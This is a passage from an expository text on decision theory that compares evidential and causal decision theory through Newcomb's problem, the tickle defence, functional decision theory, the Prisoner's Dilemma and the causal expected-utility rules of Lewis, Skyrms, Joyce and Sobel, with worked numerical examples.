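$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

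Disease is probabilistically independent of exercise because the benefit of exercise exactly offsets the extra risk among the people who tend to choose it. But if everybody exercised, half of them would still be carriers, and the rate of disease would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If nobody exercised, it would be 0.6.

The hidden coin also gave equal probabilities under both acts, but the woman's chance of winning would have been ½ whichever side she called. In the exercise case, the probability of disease would be lower with exercise, though the equal rates don't show this.

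Suppose that the disease has utility −100 and exercise has utility −5, and that a woman who does not know whether she has the gene uses the population's rates as her credences. On EDT, exercising is worth −50 − 5 = −55 and not exercising −50, so she should not exercise. On CDT, the figures are −45 and −60, so she should. If a genetic test shows that she has the gene, exercising is better on EDT too, at −65 against −80. If the test shows that she doesn't, exercising is again better on EDT, at −25 against −40. So on EDT she should exercise whatever the test shows, but should not exercise if she hasn't taken it.

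### The well-informed friend

Causal decision theorists turn this oddity into a general argument. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version for Newcomb's problem, with these premises:

1. A friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants whatever is best for the agent.
2. If the box is empty, he would advise her to take both, since a thousand dollars is better than nothing.
3. If it contains the million, he would also advise her to take both, since 1,001,000 is better than 1,000,000.
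4. If she knows what such a friend would advise, she should do it.

It follows that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, even if the friend does not exist, because she can work out what the friend would advise. In most decisions, the agent cannot do this. For example, a friend who had seen the hidden coin would advise the woman to call the side that is showing, but she cannot work out which side that is.

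Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, explains the basic intuition behind CDT through a friend, Fred, who knows everything except what the agent will choose and what her choice will cause. Ideally, she would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Fred therefore judges her acts as news, much as a follower of EDT would. But since he already knows what is in the box, he learns nothing about it from her choice, and only the effects of her choice can please or disappoint him.

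This makes the argument's claim about the friend hard to reject, so an evidentialist has to reject the claim that the agent should defer to him. The evidentialist can say that the agent's choice is evidence about the box for the agent but not for the friend, and that the two can therefore reasonably favour different acts.

The drawback of that answer is that a follower of EDT would pay not to look into the box herself. If she looked, EDT would tell her to take both boxes whatever she saw. Looking is therefore bad news, because people who take both boxes have usually found the opaque one empty. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates that she would pay up to 799,000 dollars not to look if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and up to 979,000 if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Paying not to look conflicts with a theorem of the statistician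 I. J. Good, that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding. The value of learning the state, as calculated for the coin, can never be negative, but that calculation gives each state the same probability whatever the agent does.

Lewis charged that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, question this charge. They admit it can seem strange to ask how probable an earlier fact is given an act that cannot affect it. But an agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act only needs to consider the possibilities in which she performs it, and the conditional probability measures how likely the fact is among those possibilities.

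### "Why aren't you rich?"

The person who pays not to look also ends up richer, on average, than the person who looks and takes both boxes, which is the basis of the main argument for EDT. Wells imagines two people who face Newcomb's problem every month and forget it each time. Eva takes one box and Casey takes both. With the 99 per cent predictor, Eva averages 990,000 dollars a month and Casey 11,000. The argument is then:

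1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are on average richer than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives them rational advice and CDT gives them irrational advice.

A shorter version assumes that the rational act is the one with the highest average return. Wells objects that this begs the question, because "average return" here means expected utility as EDT defines it.

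Both sides accept that Eva is richer, but causalists explain it differently. She finds a full box nearly every month and Casey hardly ever does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them with airline passengers. Those in business class are richer than those in economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. Wells gives a closer comparison, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, although each of them gives up a thousand dollars a month.

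This comparison shows that wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but an evidentialist can resist applying it to Newcomb's problem. If someone knows her own eye colour, her choice gives her no evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends taking both, as Wells notes. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, rewards a tendency to make the very choice under discussion.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, takes both boxes himself but concludes that the argument ends in a standoff. He would like everyone to agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he supposes that the predictor announces he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally *by the standards of EDT*. If either choice were irrational by those standards, the million would go to the people who made it, which would make it rational.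 If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational and nobody would get the million, so taking both boxes would be better by a thousand and there would be no tie. Since the policy is impossible, a follower of EDT can never expect the irrational choice to be the one that pays, and has no reason to accept the causalist's excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow also defends the view that the argument does not resolve the dispute. Gallow tries to connect the causalist's choices with riches in another way, by arguing that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not possessing it.

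Wells thinks that comparisons of wealth are fair when everyone has had the same opportunities, and he constructs a case in which they favour CDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or an invoice for 4,000. The agent must take the box, but can choose whether to pay 3,000 for it. Paying is obviously foolish. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her not to pay, and off if it contains the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. She can look at the light for free, or pay 2,000 to choose without looking.

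With a predictor who is never wrong, EDT values her options as follows:

| | Take the box for nothing | Pay 3,000 for the box |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the light on | 2,667 | 3,000 |
| She sees the light off | −4,000 | −3,667 |
| She does not look | 1,000 | −2,000 |

If the light is on, paying is good news for Eva, because the predictor must have expected her to pay, and the box must then contain the cheque. If the light is off, not paying is the worst possible news, because the box must then contain the invoice. So Eva would pay 3,000 after seeing either light. Since she foresees this, she gives up 2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses 1,000 a month on average. Casey looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains 1,000 a month on average. The contents of the box depended only on a coin, so Casey cannot have had better luck in the long run.

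This argument is stronger than the original, because nobody has rewarded Casey for being the kind of person she is. But Eva loses because she decides again at each stage. If she could commit beforehand to taking the box for nothing, EDT would advise her to do so, and she would earn as much as Casey.

### The tickle defence

Some evidentialists deny that their theory ever makes the recommendations that causalists object to. Ellery Eells's 1982 version of this reply is known as the *tickle defence*, and the usual example is a smoker who is sure that smoking is harmless. She thinks a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and that this is why smokers get cancer more often. In the figures from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, her credence in getting cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Smoking adds 1 to her utility, whatever her health, and cancer subtracts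 10. EDT seems to value smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at −2, and so to recommend that she give up a pleasure she is sure does no harm.

The defence has three premises:

1. The gene influences her choice only by giving her a desire to smoke, the "tickle".
2. She knows whether she has this desire.
3. Once she knows this, smoking tells her nothing more about whether she has the gene.

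Given what she knows, cancer is then probabilistically independent of smoking. If the desire makes her credence in cancer 0.7, it stays 0.7 whether or not she smokes, so she may as well smoke according to both EDT and CDT.

The defence also works for exercise. Suppose a woman notices how keen she is to exercise and forms a credence $g$ that she has the gene. If her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene, her credence in the disease is $0.2 + 0.4g$ if she exercises and $0.4 + 0.4g$ if she does not. The difference is 0.2 whatever the value of $g$, and this equals the true effect of exercise.

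Critics doubt that real agents know themselves this well. The gene might give people a desire they misjudge, or influence how they weigh their reasons without causing any feeling. Lewis's remark about deliberation adds to the doubt, since an agent who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do and so must be uncertain about her beliefs, desires or the standards she will follow. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) develops Eells's idea so that the agent acquires this knowledge as she deliberates and need not have all of it at the start. Whether EDT and CDT agree then depends on how she deliberates, and they may not agree if she has to choose early.

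Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues instead that a sophisticated evidentialist who holds the tickle fixed is imitating causal reasoning. A *confounder* is a common cause that distorts the relation between an act and an outcome, and statisticians remove the distortion by holding the confounder fixed. Holding the tickle fixed has the same effect, because the tickle lies on the causal path from the gene to the act. Vassend adds that if evidentialists may justify their conditional probabilities in any way they like, the two theories no longer differ. An evidentialist could reply that the agent conditions on the tickle only because she has noticed it, as she would with any other evidence, and needs no view about causal paths. This reply works when she has noticed the tickle, but otherwise she would need causal knowledge to determine which variable to hold fixed.

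In Newcomb's problem, a successful tickle defence would not justify one-boxing. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can feel, she would know roughly what was in the opaque box once she noticed that inclination, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor might have scanned her brain for a property she cannot detect. Her choice would then remain her best evidence about what was in the box, and EDT and CDT would still disagree.

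### A predictor who is never wrong

If the predictor is certain to be right, EDT values taking one box at 1,000,000 and taking both at 1,000. Some philosophers who are undecided about the 99 per cent predictor find this case easy. They argue that the agent is certain to get a million if she takes one box and a thousand if she takes both. On their view, she can ignore the other two outcomes in the table because they will not happen. She is choosing between a million and a thousand, so she should take one box.

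The grower whose spray never failed could cross out two cells in this way, but only because spraying affects the crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard Sobel's view that making the prediction certain does not change the character of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets her million. Given that choice, she was certain to get it, but she still would have done better by taking both. The outcome of 1,001,000 does not occur because she leaves the second box, and the million would still have been there if she had taken it.

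Neither theory treats certainty as a special case. With a predictor of accuracy $q$, EDT favours one-boxing by $(2q-1) \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000$, which rises smoothly to 999,000 as $q$ approaches 1. CDT favours two-boxing by 1,000 at every value of $q$. Someone who would take both boxes when the predictor errs once in a billion cases, but only one box when it never errs, needs to explain why so small a difference should matter.

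One possible explanation is that an infallible predictor *would have* foreseen whatever she did. If she had taken both boxes, he would have known, and the opaque box would have been empty. This is a *backtracking* counterfactual, which supposes a change in the present and infers a change in the past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who insists on eight hours' sleep and who would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight if he had got up at six instead of eight. Gibbard and Harper exclude this reading of "would". For them, a predictor can be right every time even if it is not true that he would have been right had she chosen differently. If his accuracy comes from the past and the laws of nature, which together fix her choice, it is less clear what would have been different if she had chosen otherwise.

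*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts Gibbard and Harper's reading but argues against two-boxing on other grounds, by examining what an agent who has decided to take both boxes could be aiming at. She does not expect to get the most money by doing so, since she believes that one-boxers get a million. She can only say that she aims to get more than she *would* if she took one box. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to a plain aim, one that she can state without "would". For example, if a businessman wants to earn more than his rival would have earned, and believes that the rival would have made a million, he acquires the plain aim of earning more than a million. The two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But she also believes that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, so this aim gives her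 no reason to prefer both.

A two-boxer can reject this principle, since it excludes the comparison her theory rests on. She might also claim a plain aim that satisfies it, such as having the thousand dollars in the transparent box, which she can achieve only by taking both boxes. This returns us to the original question of whether that aim is worth pursuing when one-boxers are so much richer.

### Functional decision theory

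*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, recommends one-boxing without backtracking or treating acts as news. On this view, a good predictor must somehow have worked out what the agent's decision procedure would produce. When two calculators add the same numbers, neither causes the other to display its answer, but both answers depend on the same fact of arithmetic. Similarly, the prediction and the agent's choice could both depend on what her procedure yields for this problem.

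FDT develops Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory*. The Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem* states the rule behind such theories as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." In timeless decision theory, the agent's causal model contains an extra variable for that output, which influences both her act and the prediction. She calculates her expected payoff supposing that the output is "one box", and again supposing that it is "both". With the 99 per cent predictor, the results are 990,000 and 11,000, as in EDT.

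The two theories differ over the smoker. Her gene does not compute the output of her decision procedure, so FDT treats the gene as fixed and, like CDT, permits her to smoke. FDT thus fits the intuitions of people who would take one box from a predictor but would not give up a harmless pleasure because of a gene.

The most basic objection is that FDT requires the agent to say what would follow from a logically impossible claim. If her procedure in fact yields "both", it is logically impossible for it to yield "one box", just as it is impossible for a correct calculation to have a different answer. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, calls this the problem of counterlogicals. CDT has to explain what would happen if she acted differently, which is also difficult, but a different act is at least possible.

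It is also unclear when a prediction depends on her procedure. Barnett quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by Sobel in which a psychologist who has been right in all but one of two hundred cases may rely on a gene, a study of the agent's childhood or her responses to inkblots. An inkblot test does not compute her decision. If the prediction counts as depending on her procedure merely because the two are correlated, the smoker's gene should count too. If it does not count, FDT recommends taking both boxes from this psychologist and one box from an equally accurate one who ran a simulation, although the agent may not know which method her predictor used.

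A further objection is that FDT can recommend passing up money the agent can see. Suppose she looks into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor knew that she would. A procedure that takes one box whatever it sees will usually find the million there, so FDT favours that procedure. It therefore requires her to leave the thousand dollars even when she can see the million, whereas CDT and EDT would both tell her to take the thousand as well. In the rare cases where the predictor errs, she finds the opaque box empty and still takes only that box. Wells calls this behaviour insane. Its defenders reply that people disposed to behave this way nearly always find a full box. That is a good reason to acquire the disposition in advance, but a causalist can agree and still deny that the act is rational when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar compromise for the original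 problem, in which cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational but one-boxing itself is not.

Barnett agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that CDT goes wrong in cases involving predictors and simulations, but holds that causal dependence is the right kind of dependence. He proposes that the agent choose a policy instead of a single act. Predictors and simulations of her can reflect that policy.

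### Prisoners who think alike

Nobody has met Newcomb's predictor. Lewis argues that his part can be played by another person. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two partners separately, and each must decide whether to confess. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the years in prison as negative utilities:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
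| Stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Confessing dominates, although both prisoners would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Suppose that the prisoners think alike, and that one of them is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does. On EDT, confessing is worth 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and silence is worth 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4, so she should stay silent. If her confidence in a match is $q$, EDT favours silence when $-8 + 7q > -5q$, or when $q$ is above two thirds. CDT favours confessing for every $q$, because the prisoners cannot communicate and her silence will not make her partner silent.

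To show that this is Newcomb's problem, Lewis changes the rewards. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* declines the thousand. Each prisoner's payoff table is then the same as in Newcomb's problem. The only difference is that her million depends on her partner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argues that this difference is inessential, because the prediction need not come before the choice, or be made at all. It is enough that some process the agent cannot affect tends to match what she does. One such process would be to build a replica of her, such as an atom-for-atom copy, a working scale model or a pattern of bits in a computer, and see what it chooses. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position.

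The threshold in Lewis's version is only 0.5005, so the partner can be a very poor replica. Lewis calls Prisoner's Dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and so rejects the suggestion that we can ignore Newcomb's problem because it is far-fetched. He would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. Many people find this harder to accept for perfect psychological twins, who are certain either to both stay silent or to both spend five years in prison. Their case corresponds to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and the two sides make the same arguments about both. Followers of FDT would have the twins stay silent, because both choices come from the same procedure.

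### Causal independence between players

Game theorists normally treat the players' simultaneous choices as causally independent, and they recommend confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oliver Board's *The Equivalence of Bayes and Causal Rationality in Games* (2006) makes this assumption explicit. It starts from a model by the economist Robert Aumann in which each state describes what every player does, including the agent herself. A player is *Bayes rational* in Aumann's sense if no other act would have a higher expected utility given what she believes about the others' choices. She is *causally rational* if no other act would have a higher expected utility given what she thinks the others would do *if she switched to it*. Board shows that the two standards coincide if the others' choices are causally independent of hers, so a theorist who accepts that condition can leave causation out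 of the model.

Aumann's standard gives different advice from EDT, though the two may sound alike. Suppose the prisoner who is 80 per cent confident of a match is going to stay silent. She then believes her partner is probably silent too, and Aumann's standard holds this belief fixed while she considers confessing. Confessing comes to 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, which is better than the −2.4 for staying silent, so staying silent is not Bayes rational. Under EDT, she would revise the belief when she considers confessing, which would then come to −4, so EDT favours staying silent.

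Newcomb's problem falls outside game theory as usually defined. According to Wikipedia's *Newcomb's problem*, this is because the predictor's choice is probabilistically dependent on the player's and the predictor has no preferences over the outcomes.

Players can be causally independent because they act at the same time, but they can also act in sequence, as long as neither can affect the other. Their acts are not independent if one player sees what the other has done before acting. *Two-boxing is irrational* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain by helping the other, but the farmer who must help first expects nothing in return, so he stays idle and both lose their harvests. His neighbour could respond to his help, and if the first farmer thought that this might happen, he could not treat "helps me tomorrow" as a state.

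Game theorists deal with this by treating a player's *strategy*, a complete plan for responding to whatever the others do, as what is independent. The neighbour may plan to help in any case, to help only if helped, to help only if not helped, or never to help. These four plans have the same form as the grower's four states. Suppose the farmer loses 1 by a day's work and gains 3 from his neighbour's help. He should then help when his credence in "help only if helped" exceeds his credence in "help only if not helped" by more than 1/3.

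## How causal decision theory builds dependence into expected utility

The farmer in Hume's example chooses by his credence in claims such as "if I helped him, he would help me". Causal decision theory began as a proposal to handle every decision in this way. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made it in a 1972 letter to Lewis, published as Stalnaker (1980), and Gibbard and Harper developed it. Write $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} O$ for the counterfactual "if she did $A$, $O$ would result". Their formula is

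$$EU_c(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} O_i)\,U(O_i)$$

Causal decision theory replaces EDT's conditional probability with the probability of a conditional. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is equally confident that the million would be there whether she supposes that she takes one box or both, so taking both has the higher expected utility.

Stalnaker adds that once she has taken both boxes, she should bet against finding the million, and that if she had taken one, she should have bet on finding it. He sees nothing to regret in this, because by choosing differently she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

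### When the two theories agree

In symbols, a state $S$ is causally independent of the choice between $A$ and $B$, as Gibbard and Harper define it, if and only if

$$(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S) \leftrightarrow (B \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S)$$

An agent who is certain of this has the same credence in both counterfactuals, so $S$ has the same weight in both rows of her table and she can rely on dominance.

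Gibbard and Harper also proved a result that connects their weights with EDT's. Fusco sets out the proof in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*. It assumes modus ponens (if she does $A$, and $S$ would hold if she did $A$, then $S$ holds) and *conditional excluded middle* (either $S$ would hold if she did $A$, or $S$ would fail to hold if she did $A$).

Suppose she does $A$ and $S$ holds. If it were false that $S$ would hold if she did $A$, then by conditional excluded middle $S$ would fail to hold if she did $A$. She does $A$, so by modus ponens $S$ fails, which contradicts what we supposed. Among the possibilities in which she does $A$, the counterfactual is therefore true exactly where $S$ is true, and

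$$\mathrm{Cr}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S \mid A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}((A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S) \wedge A)}{\mathrm{Cr}(A)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(S \wedge A)}{\mathrm{Cr}(A)} = \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$$

Now add that the counterfactual is probabilistically independent of the act, so that learning she will do $A$ would not change her credence in it. The left-hand side is then simply $\mathrm{Cr}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S)$, and

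$$\mathrm{Cr}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S) = \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$$

If this holds for every act and every outcome, CDT and EDT give each act the same expected utility. The proof also relies on the two logical principles, coherent credences and nonzero credence in each act. Only the independence assumption concerns the agent's particular situation. The student satisfies it if her decision to study is not evidence about how well studying would work for her.

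Newcomb's problem violates that assumption but satisfies the others. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Her credence that the million would be there if she took both is ½. Conditional on her taking both, her credence in that counterfactual falls to 0.01. As the equations require, this equals her credence that the million is there, conditional on her taking both. In calculating the expected utility of taking both, CDT uses ½ and EDT uses 0.01.

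### Anticipating what the act will reveal

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that an agent should weight outcomes by the credence she will have in the counterfactual once she has acted. In one of his examples, which Fusco presents, Mary wants to shoot a dictator, but only if she would hit him. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people murderous and ruins their aim. She currently thinks she probably has good aim and probably won't shoot.

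Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Mary's credence that she would hit if she shot is 0.83, but her credence in this given that she shoots is only 0.2. Shooting has a value of 8.3 − 1.7 = 6.6 by Gibbard and Harper's formula, and 2 − 8 = −6 with Egan's weights. Egan thinks she should not shoot. He also thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, so he wants a theory between CDT and EDT.

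Fusco shows that Gibbard and Harper's logic rules one out. Egan's weight is $\mathrm{Cr}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} S \mid A)$, which equals $\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$, as just shown, so his theory is EDT and recommends taking one box.

The result is awkward for causalists too. People normally prefer the credences they will have when they know more, so a causalist has to explain why Mary shouldn't take into account beforehand what she would learn by shooting. The causalist can answer that Egan's argument is another form of the evidential argument from Newcomb's problem, which she has already rejected. But many people who would take both boxes in that problem also feel that Mary shouldn't shoot.

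### Counterfactuals that do not follow causes

On Gibbard and Harper's formula, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility only if the counterfactuals are as causalists expect. Dorst argues that they may not be. A reliable predictor is presumably right in the actual situation and in nearly all situations close to it. Then if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be in the opaque box, and if she took both, that box would be empty. On this reading, the million's presence is not causally independent of her choice by Gibbard and Harper's test, and taking one box has the higher expected utility on their formula.

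They exclude such backtracking readings, but Dorst has another counterexample to the definition. Someone is deciding whether to go to the zoo today, and will never have another chance. If she went, it would have been true a year ago that she was a year away from going to the zoo, and if she stayed at home, it would have been false. So the definition makes a fact about last year causally dependent on today's choice, although nothing she does today affects last year.

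Howard Sobel's version of CDT handles this case. According to *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, a counterfactual counts only if the result would be a causal consequence of the act or would obtain anyway. The fact about last year is neither, so its counterfactual doesn't count. This repairs the formula, but counterfactuals can no longer be used to explain what causal independence is, because the agent now needs to know about causes to pick the right counterfactuals.

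### Coins that nobody has tossed

Conditional excluded middle is doubtful when the outcome is a matter of chance. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that whoever takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose the agent thinks there is no fact about how the coin would land, and is certain that neither "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" nor "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" is true. She gives both credence 0, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of 0. Declining also has an expected utility of 0, so the formula permits her to take a bet that is sure to lose her at least $99.

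Gallow points out that the formula needs her credence in each half of "either it would land heads or it would land tails". So it does not help a defender to say that the sentence is true as a whole although neither half is, even though Stalnaker's theory of conditionals allows this.

Fusco explains why Lewis thought this objection to conditional excluded middle "decisive". On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in all the possible worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent holds. When a coin is fair, a world where it lands heads seems no more similar to ours than one where it lands tails, but conditional excluded middle does not allow such ties.

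### Lewis's rule

Lewis's remedy, from 1981, was to let the agent's uncertainty range over *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a maximally specific proposition about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts. Exactly one of them is true, and she has no influence over which. His rule is

$$EU_c(A) = \sum_K \mathrm{Cr}(K)\,V(A \wedge K)$$

where $V(A \wedge K)$ is the value she expects if she does $A$ and $K$ is true, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities. As Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, explains, an act that does nothing to bring about a good result can still be good news, because it can be evidence for one hypothesis over another. The rule removes this evidence by giving each hypothesis the same weight for every act and holding it fixed while valuing the act. It also requires some credence in every combination of an act and a hypothesis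 she takes seriously. Lewis defended this by saying that absolute certainty amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind.

Each hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals about *chances*, one for each act. For the bet on the coin, the agent needs only one, that heads would have a chance of ½ if she took the bet. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so she declines it.

The grower gives a fuller example. Spraying still costs 1 and a living crop is worth 10. Suppose she thinks the spray does nothing and her uncertainty is about the soil:

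| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of survival if she sprays | Chance if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good soil | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Poor soil | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

$$EU_c(\text{spray}) = 0.5(8 - 1) + 0.5(2 - 1) = 4, \qquad EU_c(\text{don't}) = 0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$$

On neither hypothesis does survival depend on what she does, so not spraying is better by the cost of the spray, whatever her credences.

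Now suppose instead that she knows her soil but is unsure about the spray:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of survival if she sprays | Chance if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Spray is useless | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

$$EU_c(\text{spray}) = 0.5(8 - 1) + 0.5(2 - 1) = 4, \qquad EU_c(\text{don't}) = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$$

Spraying is worth 4, as before, but this time it is the better choice because of what would happen if she didn't spray. If her credence that the spray works is $k$, the advantage of spraying over not spraying is $6k - 1$, so she should spray if $k$ is more than one sixth.

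Lewis's rule and EDT can disagree about the useless spray if growers with good soil are keener on spraying. Suppose the grower's credence in good soil is 0.8 given that she sprays and 0.2 given that she does not. EDT then values spraying at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and not spraying at 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. Lewis's rule still gives 4 and 5, as long as she thinks she is equally likely to spray or not.

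Stalnaker claimed that a causal rule could also handle mixed cases, in which the act is both a cause of the outcome and evidence about it. If the spray added 0.15 to the chance of survival on either soil, survival would be 0.51 more probable given spraying than given not spraying, with the soil accounting for the other 0.36. Under Lewis's rule, only the 0.15 counts. It is worth 1.5 to her, which is enough to justify the spray.

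### Skyrms's factors outside the agent's influence

Brian Skyrms reached nearly the same rule without counterfactuals, whose meaning he thought too ambiguous to build on. He divides the relevant facts into those outside the agent's influence and those she may influence. If $K_i$ is a full specification of the facts she cannot influence and $C_j$ a specification of those she may, the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is

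$$EU_c(A) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cr}(K_i) \sum_j \mathrm{Cr}(C_j \mid K_i \wedge A)\,U(C_j \wedge K_i \wedge A)$$

In the grower's case, the $K_i$ describe the soil and the $C_j$ describe whether the crop survives. The inner sum calculates evidential expected utility within one kind of soil, and the outer sum averages the results over the kinds of soil, using weights that do not depend on the act.

Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates why the division matters with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone who thinks both biases equally likely has a credence of ½ in heads if she tosses it, although she is certain that the chance is not ½. This conditional credence summarises her opinions about the two possible chances. Using it is harmless if tossing the coin gives her no evidence about its bias. If tossing were evidence of a bias towards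 heads, the conditional credence would favour tossing more than her present opinions about the coin justify, but EDT would still use it.

Armendt treats Lewis's theory, once its counterfactuals are spelled out, as formally equivalent to Skyrms's, and Gallow proves a version of this. The two rules give the same expected utility for any given act if both sorts of hypothesis settle the chances given each act, one set of hypotheses subdivides the other, and the agent's credences follow the chances. Skyrms accepted Lewis's formulation, provided he could define the counterfactuals in his own way.

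### Joyce, Sobel and imaging

James Joyce and Sobel build the dependence into the probabilities instead of the states. Conditioning on an act discards every possible world in which the agent does something else and scales up her credence in the rest. *Imaging* on the act discards nothing. It moves the credence of each world to the world or worlds that would have been actual if she had done the act. For an agent in Newcomb's problem who thinks herself equally likely to take one box or both, the results are:

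| World | Credence | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Imaging adds the top row's 0.495 to the third row, because the million would still have been there if she had taken both boxes.

Let $w^A(C)$ be the probability that $C$ would have had if she had done $A$ in world $w$. Her imaged credence, and the rule that uses it, are

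$$\mathrm{Cr}^A(C) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}(w)\,w^A(C), \qquad EU_c(A) = \sum_w \mathrm{Cr}^A(w)\,V(w)$$

An untossed coin is not a problem, because half the credence in a world where she declines the bet can move to a world where she bets and the coin lands heads, and the other half to a world where she bets and it lands tails.

Joyce also allows for cases in which even the chances are unsettled. He requires only that the agent's imaged credence in $C$ be at least her expectation of the chance $C$ would have had, and at most one minus her expectation of the chance not-$C$ would have had. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that the coin would have had a ½ chance of landing heads, and gives her remaining 20 per cent to its having no definite chance. Both expectations are then 0.4, so her imaged credence in heads can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

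Sobel's rule and Lewis's give different advice to someone who believes in premonitions. Rabinowicz describes an agent who is sure that an act would start a process with an even chance of a good outcome, but has a hunch that the outcome will occur if she acts. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the act costs 6, and her credence in the prize given the act is 0.7. Lewis's rule uses her credences within each hypothesis and values the act at 7 − 6 = 1, while Sobel's uses the chances and values it at 5 − 6 = −1. Lewis considered such agents a harder problem for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Rabinowicz argues that Lewis could not dismiss them as irrational, because Lewis held that decision theory should advise people on the basis of whatever beliefs they have.

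### Why the choice of states matters

EDT gives the same result however the agent divides up the possibilities. Jeffrey's equation

$$V(A) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)\,V(A \wedge S)$$

holds for any set of states, provided exactly one of them must be true. Lewis's rule looks similar, with $\mathrm{Cr}(S)$ in place of $\mathrm{Cr}(S \mid A)$, but it needs the right states.

Suppose the woman is again calling a coin, this time with a 0.6 chance of heads. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, whichever call she makes, so calling heads has an expected utility of 0.6 and calling tails 0.4. Suppose also that she thinks she is equally likely to make either call, so her credence in winning is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If she uses "I win" and "I lose" as states, the rule gives both calls an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

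The same thing happens whenever the states are sets of equally good worlds. If every world in $S$ has the value $v_S$, then $V(A \wedge S) = v_S$ for each act that is compatible with $S$. If all the acts are compatible with all the states, then

$$\sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,V(A \wedge S) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cr}(S)\,v_S$$

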